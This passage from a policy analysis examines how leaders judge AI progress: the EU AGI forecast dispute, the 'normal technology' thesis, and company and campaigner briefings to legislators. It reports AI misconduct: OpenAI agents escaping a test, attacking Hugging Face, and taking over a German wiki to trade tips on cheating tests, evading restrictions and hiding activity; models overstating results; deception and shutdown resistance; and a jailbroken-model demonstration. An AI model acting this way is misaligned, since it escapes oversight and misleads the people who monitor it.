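The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out where the date came from. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied quotations from the heads of three companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

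On November 10, 2025, the council published an open letter from scientists to von der Leyen. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) gives the number of signatories as 73. The letter, excerpted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories asked her to withdraw the claim, check companies' marketing more carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later, more than 200 people had signed.

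According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This is hard to reconcile with the speech unless "approach" is read very loosely. Von der Leyen also didn't say whose forecast 2050 had been, though it resembles the dates researchers gave in surveys. If she was comparing researchers' old forecasts with executives' new ones, part of the 24-year change came from switching sources.

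The letter's charge of inaccuracy looks weaker now. AI failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the month of her speech but solved nearly all of them by November 2026, so it has approached human reasoning in some areas. The complaint about her sources is still valid. Predictions from three chief executives whose companies the Commission regulates were a poor basis for a public forecast, even one that turned out to be roughly right.

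Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who criticize the Commission in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, also cite Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who said that machines had surpassed human intelligence for the first time. He endorsed Huang in the same speech. But other leaders don't fit the pattern. Trump dismissed warnings from the heads of AI companies in September 2026, and the British minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged the uncertainty about AGI without giving a date.

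### Do hopes for AGI crowd out present harms?

Salvaggio supports the last step by arguing that faith in AGI lets governments postpone hard decisions. He calls this "generality debt". His example is accepting AI's rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will later solve climate change.

Shrishak and Birhane look for the effect in EU policy. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, and the environmental regulator has warned that Ireland is not on track to meet its emissions targets. They also cite GPT@EC, the Commission's own generative AI project, which is expected to cost about €7 million over three years.

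These problems are real, but a belief in AGI may not have caused them. An office might buy a chatbot because it is useful today, and Europe might want data centres to run existing software. Leaders can also worry about advanced AI without neglecting other subjects. At the April 2026 roundtable, members of Congress raised both distant dangers and existing problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether governments that talk more about AGI do less about present harms.

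### AI as a normal technology

The most careful version of the criticism accepts that AI is improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they discouraged readers from adopting their view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, arguing that one product should not change anyone's idea of where AI is heading.

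Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, restated the case in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations rebuild their work around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

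His main precedent is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, so a factory could be laid out around an assembly line. The new layout also required new training and labour laws.

Narayanan believes unreliability is one reason organisations are slow to adopt AI. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, so a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it useless for most unsupervised work. The usual benchmarks give both agents the same score. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five to ten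 percentage points.

He also argues that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI speeds up a share $c$ of a job by a factor of $s$, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

With $c = 1/3$ and $s = 10$, the engineer works about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5. But this limit holds only if AI doesn't help with the other two-thirds of the work, and a model that could also plan and test software would remove much of the limit.

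Critics of the theory doubt that history is a good guide. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't refute the theory. A bigger difficulty is that Narayanan himself says the theory holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that builds better versions of itself. A government relying on the theory would therefore still need to watch for such a break.

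### What AI could and could not do in 2026

One reason to think such a break was not close, Narayanan said, is that AI does best on tasks whose results can be checked, and creativity is hard to check. He acknowledged a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but thought language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries.

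Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The results after his talk were harder to call narrow. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

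Anyone who told a minister in 2025 that language models could not do serious reasoning gave bad advice. But these results fit Narayanan's view that AI does best on tasks where the answer can be checked, because mathematical proofs can be checked. They also do not contradict LeCun's view about the physical world, because mathematics, like language, consists of symbols.

AI research itself is a better test of whether AI might soon speed up its own development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human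 method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work, but the original authors rejected both results. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* calls such findings "early evidence", which is a fair description given how few tasks were tested and how fast the field moves. AI can also speed up research by running experiments and fixing code, without inventing anything, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests it already does.

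### Faster models and slower workplaces

A leader who understands how fast AI is improving can still misjudge how fast people will put it to use. The EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, appears to have made this kind of misjudgment. According to Science|Business, she seems to have relied on a study which claimed that scientists working with AI discovered 44% more materials. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had disowned the study in May 2025, and a Commission spokesperson did not deny that it was her source.

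Leaders can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that models are improving slowly because workplaces are changing slowly. Narayanan says that AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. A minister who looked only at employment could have missed the improvement.

The speed that matters depends on the decision. Plans for retraining workers or saving money in a tax office depend mostly on how fast AI is adopted, and Narayanan's timescale of decades may be a better guide to them than a benchmark. Defending a hospital's computers depends much more on how fast AI's capabilities improve, because a criminal with a model as good at breaking into systems as Anthropic's Mythos would not have to wait for an employer to reorganise.

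Narayanan also rejects the idea, popular in Washington, that the first country to build AGI will collect the economic rewards. He thinks no single laboratory advance will produce them, because they depend on what companies and governments do with the technology afterwards. The same applies to von der Leyen's budget, much of which goes to farms and poorer regions. How soon those places benefit from AI will depend more on whether people there can use it than on when models become able to reason.

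## How AI companies brief governments

At the June 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi asked about an experiment he had learned about in a meeting with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Throughout 2026, AI companies held similar private meetings with senators, committee staff, cabinet secretaries and heads of government. The companies can describe a model before anyone outside the company has used it. They also want to sell it and influence the laws that will apply to it.

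### Who asks, who attends and what stays secret

Either the company or the government can propose a briefing. On July 31, 2026, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Sam Altman to request one. They wanted to know more about an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Other briefings grow out of regular contact, and it is often unclear who proposed them.

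Companies may brief legislators or their staff. Staff briefings get less attention, but aides draft questions and bills, and often pass on what they hear to legislators who couldn't attend.

A closed-door briefing keeps out the press and the public, though members can talk about it afterwards and several usually do. Only people entitled to see secret material can attend a classified briefing, and they can't repeat the secret parts. Unlike a hearing, neither kind normally produces a public transcript. A committee that wants public answers can ask for a witness instead. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, did this when he formally asked Anthropic to testify (Garbarino, 2025).

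| 2026 | Who briefed | Audience | Form | Reported subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Senate Banking Republicans, then Elizabeth Warren | Closed-door | Chip exports, state AI laws, safety |
| Late April | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | House Homeland Security staff | Classified | Models that can hack, infrastructure, Chinese copying |
| May 13 | Anthropic | Members of the same committee | Closed-door, with a live demonstration | Claude Mythos finding flaws in software |
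| June 17 | Heads of several AI companies | G7 leaders | Closed-door lunch | Forecasts and international rules |
| Late July | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Cabinet secretaries and members of Congress | Private meetings | OpenAI's coming models |

Most public information about these meetings comes from senators, aides and company spokespeople who chose to talk to reporters, so it probably leans towards what they wanted known.

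### The Senate in 2023

Altman first testified to the Senate in May 2023, and the senators were friendly. A news report from the time, republished by techyes, describes them thanking him and seeming encouraged by his support for safety rules. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he might like to work at any agency Congress created to regulate AI.

That summer Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, arranged three briefings for all senators, one of them classified. In the autumn he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with labour and civil rights leaders. Senators mostly listened and had to submit their questions in writing.

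The format annoyed some senators, but it had an advantage over most of the 2026 briefings because critics of the companies were in the room. If an executive made an implausible forecast, someone with no stake in the company could object immediately. Senators who meet with one company at a time have to raise any objections themselves.

Altman's advice also changed. In 2023 he urged Congress to regulate AI, but in May 2025 he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). He may have learned something in between, and the political mood in Washington had certainly changed. A senator who simply adopted his view in 2023 would have had to replace it two years later.

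### Amodei and the Banking Republicans

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held a closed meeting on AI policy with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on February 10, 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday* (Rabello, 2026). He then met privately with Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes what three senators heard from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said Amodei believed Congress must replace any state AI laws it overrides, and added, "I think he's right." Mike Rounds of South Dakota had noticed that Amodei disagreed with Jensen Huang, the CEO of chipmaker Nvidia, about selling chips to China. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said she and Amodei had discussed AI safety and keeping advanced chips in the United States.

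The same day, Warren announced a bill with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China. A House committee had already approved a similar bill in January, so Amodei was at most supporting an effort that was under way.

None of the three senators is quoted on how fast AI is improving. They came away with positions on chips and state laws, as one would expect from lobbying. Amodei may have given them forecasts that they didn't mention to reporters.

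Anthropic has a commercial reason to want the chip ban, since it would hold back Chinese competitors, while Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose it. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang had met the same group of Republicans behind closed doors in December 2025, so the senators had heard both sides in private. Some of what Amodei wanted seemed to go against his own interest. He told Axios in January that his message to lawmakers included taxing very rich AI executives.

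When Huang later had a private dinner with Republican senators, Warren complained in a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's site that he couldn't find "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public". He had declined her invitation to testify at the committee's AI hearing the month before. Warren had met Amodei privately herself, so her complaint is stronger as an objection to Huang's refusal to testify than to private meetings.

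### From classified briefings to a live demonstration

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a new model that was good at hacking. Anthropic's was Mythos, and OpenAI's was GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it was releasing in stages. Late that month, each company gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a separate classified briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

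A committee aide said the sessions covered both the danger to critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The companies' statements about their models' abilities stayed secret. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff.

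Both companies were also trying to get their models into federal agencies, so the people they briefed worked for a possible customer. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was discussing the use of Mythos across the government, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On May 13, Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model to members of the House Homeland Security Committee. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, led the session with Josh Tilstra from its national security staff, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Members watched the model reason through weaknesses in software. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* cites an aide who described the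 session as one of the first live demonstrations to Congress.

Lou Correa, a California Democrat, told Nickel and Miller (2026), in *House Homeland gets live demonstration of Anthropic’s Mythos model*, that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos to demonstrate "how to break into my bank account." James Walkinshaw of Virginia said the session "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats".

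Members asked when China would catch up, how to keep America's advantage in computing power, and whether the dispute with the Pentagon was keeping Mythos out of other agencies. They were particularly interested in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and reportedly did not have full access. Garbarino said afterwards that it would be "great if we could use it in our government service".

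That reaction would help Anthropic sell its model, though it may also be the correct one. A tool that finds flaws is useful to people defending a network, and CISA would have been worse off without it. But Anthropic chose what to demonstrate, and good demonstrations rarely include failures. The accounts by CyberScoop, GovExec and Nickel and Miller do not mention anyone asking how often the model failed or how much expert help it needed.

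Several of the members with the most reason to attend missed it. Ogles and Ramirez, who lead the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, had other commitments. Ramirez's staff planned to tell her about it. Ogles said he would hold a hearing on Mythos, and the committee's Democrats asked Anthropic for a classified briefing.

### Does a demonstration teach pace or only alarm?

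The Mythos demonstration, like a single session with a chatbot, could show Correa how fast AI is improving only if he also saw an older model attempt the same break-in. Anthropic was well placed to arrange that, since it builds a new model every few months and keeps records of how the old ones performed. None of the three accounts mentions such a comparison.

Garbarino touched on pace when he asked, "When will China catch up?" He suggested that China "could be only six to 12 months behind us". If he was right, a Chinese company would have a model like Mythos between November 2026 and May 2027. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about 40% as long as the leader can, and a model twelve months behind can handle tasks about a seventh as long. METR's tasks cover more than hacking, so these figures are only a rough guide to the gap in hacking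 ability.

In July, two months after the demonstration, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In an article republished by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), Bloomberg described it as a rival to the best American models. Kimi K3 may have been weaker at hacking, but Garbarino was right to treat the American lead as temporary. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had made a similar point about Mythos in May, saying that "there will be many others that will come after".

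A demonstration can therefore get people thinking about speed, especially if a rival is involved. But the members mostly asked about America's position relative to China, and a country can stay ahead while both countries' models improve faster than either government can cope with.

Another session that April suggests that the alarm does not come only from the companies. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre on terrorism invited all House members to try "jailbroken" models, which lack the safeguards that make ordinary chatbots refuse dangerous requests. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) reports that the department and the committee hosted the session and that government researchers gave the presentations. Members saw the models give help that an ordinary chatbot would have withheld.

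They were at least as frightened as the members who later watched Mythos. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Ogles told reporters that AI was "advancing so rapidly and Congress is light years behind".

Ogles was right about how fast AI is developing, but he can't have learned it from the session, which showed what happens when somebody removes a model's safeguards. That would be a problem even if models never improved again. He said that most of the tools were easy to get off the shelf, and he seems to have been alarmed by that and expressed his alarm as a view about how fast AI is improving. The committee could find out how common this is by asking members, before and after the next demonstration, what they expect the best model to be able to do in a year.

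### Forecasts over lunch

The clearest account of company heads telling leaders how soon to expect powerful AI comes from the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on June 17. Brookings describes a working lunch there between the heads of government and Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and other AI executives.

According to TechRound, a British start-up news site, Amodei expected models to surpass people in most domains within one to two years, while Hassabis said three to five. Altman expected systems with "astonishing power" within another year or two, a prediction so vague that it would be hard to prove wrong.

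A leader could have tested these forecasts by asking what the same companies had said a year earlier. In June 2025, Clark had given late 2026 or early 2027 as a possible date for "powerful AI". Amodei's new range was mid-2027 to mid-2028. This is weak evidence that the date was slipping, because the two men were describing slightly different things and Clark had only called his date possible, but it would have been worth asking Amodei about the difference at lunch.

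Amodei also asked countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to leave China out, according to a CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A leader who accepts the one-to-two-year forecast will find these requests much harder to put off.

### Altman's preview in July

On July 21 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that Sam Altman would come to Washington the following week to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next family of models. Lehane promised "really interesting capabilities", particularly for work. Altman was scheduled to meet the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Semafor. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had also invited Altman and Jensen Huang, but his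 office would not say what was on the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

These reports appeared before the meetings, so they describe what OpenAI planned to present rather than what Altman showed. The plan was well suited to the fast pace of AI development, because a preview lets officials prepare for models before they go on sale.

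When Altman described OpenAI's next product to administration officials, they were finishing a voluntary process for reviewing new models, due on August 1. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft and sent in edits. The administration then announced that the framework was finished without saying what was in it.

The government also influenced OpenAI. Earlier in July, the company had changed GPT-5.6 during talks with the government before releasing it. According to Fortune (2026), Altman did not say what the changes were, but he approved of the testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Outsiders can't tell which side persuaded the other without the list of changes or the text of the framework.

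### The wiki incident

On September 4, 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had, beginning in May, taken over a little-used German wiki for programmers and turned it into a message board. The agents exchanged advice on cheating in tests, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, cites two people who said company officials had learned of the takeover weeks before the article appeared and kept it quiet.

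Outside researchers had found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

Some of Reuters' sources said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It also said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, so a report on that attack would not have covered it. The day after the story appeared, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It argued that the industry had no standard for doing so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

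On August 10, 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI to ask, among other things, how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing. OpenAI answered on August 31. In his reply, Casar (2026) complained that a footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them.

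Reuters published its story four days after OpenAI's answer. If its sources were right that officials had known for weeks, OpenAI already knew about the wiki when it sent Casar that footnote. His question covered every such case, so the defence that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face doesn't help OpenAI here.

Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on September 9 that, according to the researchers, OpenAI seemed to have known about the problem by June and cut off the agents' access. If so, the company already knew when Altman previewed its next models in his July briefings. The June date is an inference, partly from visits to the wiki that the researchers traced to OpenAI, and Reuters says only "weeks". Blumenthal was also promoting a bill to require independent audits, which his letter mentions.

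European officials may have known more than American ones. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. No American law required a report about the wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received one but would not say when.

Casar had sent Anthropic similar questions, and its answers suggest that a company may also brief lawmakers before it knows about its own security incidents. According to Casar's (2026) summary of those answers, one of Anthropic's models was involved in a security incident in April that went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began going through its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The staff who demonstrated Mythos in May therefore couldn't have told members about the April incident.

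Casar said Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of his questions. He is not neutral, since he and Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence, but his letters link to both companies' replies, so readers can check his complaints.

### How much a company's word is worth

Companies usually have several interests, and not all of them favour exaggeration. A firm preparing to sell shares wants investors to think its models are extraordinary and regulators to think those models are under control. It could therefore overstate how quickly its models are improving and understate how often they misbehave.

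When Altman visited Congress in June, OpenAI was preparing to file for a share listing and lobbying against any requirement for government approval of new models (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*). Such a requirement could slow releases and hurt profits.

A leader can allow for this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim $L$ after hearing some evidence $E$:

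$$P(L \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(E \mid L)\,P(L) + P(E \mid \text{not } L)\,(1 - P(L))}$$

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is a real leap, and then the company says it is. Companies nearly always say so. If this one would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 70% of the time when it wasn't, the senator should raise the estimate only to about 37%. Suppose instead that the company runs a live test that would succeed 90% of the time if the model were a real leap and 10% of the time otherwise. A success should raise the estimate from 30% to about 79%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a demonstration deserves more weight than an executive's assurance, provided the company hasn't picked a task it knew the model could do.

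Admissions that hurt the company deserve more weight for the same reason. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, as Blumenthal notes in his letter. A company has little to gain from saying that if it isn't true. Keeping Mythos off the market was also costly for Anthropic, though it brought the company a lot of attention.

### The companies' case

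The heads of the leading AI companies say they don't want governments to accept their claims unchecked. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. On the June visit when he argued against compulsory approval, Altman also asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing. These positions are compatible because the government can learn what a model can do through testing without having the power to block its release.

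OpenAI later went further. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for "mandatory national AI safety requirements". Lehane published it on September 9, five days after the Reuters story, which may have influenced the timing.

People can agree that AI needs oversight and still disagree about who should provide it. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that September. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

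The best argument for company briefings is that nobody else can give them so early. In April very few people had used Mythos, and most of them worked for Anthropic or for organisations it had chosen. The head of the National Security Agency briefed Warner and the Senate Intelligence chairman, Tom Cotton, on the model, so a government agency can also give these briefings, but only once it has access.

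Congress also cannot rely on the administration to pass on what it knows. In June the White House imposed an export ban on two Anthropic models over security fears, and several lawmakers said days later that they had received no formal briefing. Ted Cruz, whose Senate committee oversees AI policy, had seen only "what's been reported in the press", according to *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). Lawmakers would have had even less information if they had refused to meet the companies.

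A more practical change would be to hear from other people too, and to do more of it in public. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, twenty House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings where AI chief executives would answer questions under oath and independent experts would also testify. By September 4 no committee was preparing such a hearing, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). In the first week of December, members "laid into" Huang at a series of hearings, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). He had first met the Banking Republicans a year earlier, behind closed doors.

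## Briefings by campaigners and independent scientists

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published far more about its private meetings with politicians than AI companies have about theirs. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126, and only their staff attended the other 14. Of the sample, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

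Her accounts are the closest thing to a recent survey of what British politicians know about AI. But they are a campaigner's impressions from conversations in which nobody formally tested the politicians' knowledge.

### What politicians knew beforehand

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that around 80–85% of the first 70 or so lawmakers briefed were only "somewhat familiar" with AI. Most of this group had occasionally used a chatbot for something simple, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few followed the wider debate.

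Some of the misunderstandings she encountered were about how AI works. Politicians assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. They were very surprised to learn that when models deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. One parliamentarian was confident that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would step in, because "that is what boards are for". A pseudonymous American advocate whom García Martínez quotes had similar experiences in Washington, including with a congressional district office director who wanted material explaining what a data centre is.

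Only one of her examples has much to do with the pace of AI. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She says this view was fairly common. It is what one would expect from people who had only given AI easy tasks.

She attributes the lack of knowledge mainly to a shortage of staff time. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mostly deal with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Most of the staff she spoke to wanted to learn more about AI but said they were too busy. Several people, especially MPs and their aides, also told her that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits.

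The 80–85% figure is hard to interpret. García Martínez doesn't define "somewhat familiar", and an organisation that exists to inform politicians has an interest in finding them uninformed. Her sample was also self-selected. She began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, which should have made the sample better informed than average. But parliamentarians who already understood AI well might have declined a 45-minute introduction to it, which would have had the opposite effect. ControlAI hasn't published how many people declined, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

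### What the signatories agreed to

After explaining the risks, ControlAI asked each politician to support a public statement. About one in three of the first 70 did, and by May 5, 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster. Staff and MPs who saw an early version had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

The statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories agree that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A sceptic could accept this, because it only reports what other people have said. In the second, the signatories praise specialised AI and then make their boldest claim, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful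 AI systems, which would not be hard for a Labour MP to support.

García Martínez regards a public stance as a sign that politicians "understand the issue". Taking one shows that they have heard of the danger and don't mind being associated with it. But the statement includes no date or claim about how fast AI is improving, so someone who thought superintelligence was a century away could sign it without contradiction.

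Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and one of the campaign's most prominent supporters, told Ahmed (2026) of superintelligent systems, "We have no idea when these systems could come into play." Ahmed's article *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* suggests that AGI could be as little as three years away. Berger's answer is defensible given how much the experts disagree, and it shows that a politician can be alarmed about superintelligence without having a timeline for it.

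The briefing may be partly responsible. García Martínez recommends citing famous signatories, opinion polls, comparisons with bridges and medicines, and an experiment in which AI models schemed. None of her talking points is a dated forecast or a measurement of progress. She advises against dense technical detail because politicians have to be able to repeat the argument in their own words. That is sensible advice for winning support, but a pair of test scores from two dates is also easy to repeat, and a politician would learn more from it about how fast AI is developing.

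### How much the briefings caused

The most detailed assessment of the campaign's effect is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources.

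Their own figures support this less well if one counts only MPs. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The table uses the assessment's numbers for the three rival campaigns that are easiest to compare and adds a monthly rate.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
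| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, which spent much of its time on peers and devolved politicians and had a far less familiar subject. The People's Pledge started with 61% of the public already in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask's 412 signatures were on a parliamentary motion, a small commitment according to the assessment. Still, the claim that ControlAI was "among the fastest" depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures.

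A fast campaign could also have recruited people who would have signed anyway. lgonza and the co-author report that about 48.5% of politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. If one politician attended each of the just over 160 meetings, that makes fewer than 80 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 signatures must have come about some other way. The assessment attributes only five to ten to emails from constituents. Others presumably signed because a colleague had, which would be an indirect effect of the briefings.

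Outside events also helped. García Martínez names the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the growing visibility of AI in daily life. Separating their influence from that of the meetings would require knowing how many similar politicians came to the same view without a briefing. ControlAI could find this out fairly easily. Since it intends to approach every legislator eventually, it could choose at random whom to invite first, then ask both groups the same questions before inviting the rest.

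Recruitment has slowed since December, which is another reason for caution. García Martínez says support began to spread by itself once 40 or 50 people had signed, and that the message is now travelling "faster and faster". Signatures did speed up in 2025, from roughly four a month until mid-May to about eleven a month from then until December, when the total passed 100. But the next 25 took nearly five months, and at the end of July Ahmed was still reporting "more than 125". ControlAI may have persuaded most of the people who were easy to persuade, or turned to other work. Its supporters raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January and tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March.

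Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the organisation's work also led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI, as well as Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By the time of the Effective Altruism Forum assessment, ControlAI's only employee in Canada had met about 100 lawmakers in nine months.

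The meetings plausibly put these people on the witness list, but it is unclear whether Canada would have held hearings without the meetings. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) shows that its social affairs committee met in February to examine the impact of AI in general, and a committee with such a broad subject needs witnesses regardless of who has briefed its members.

### The Senate briefing of September 16

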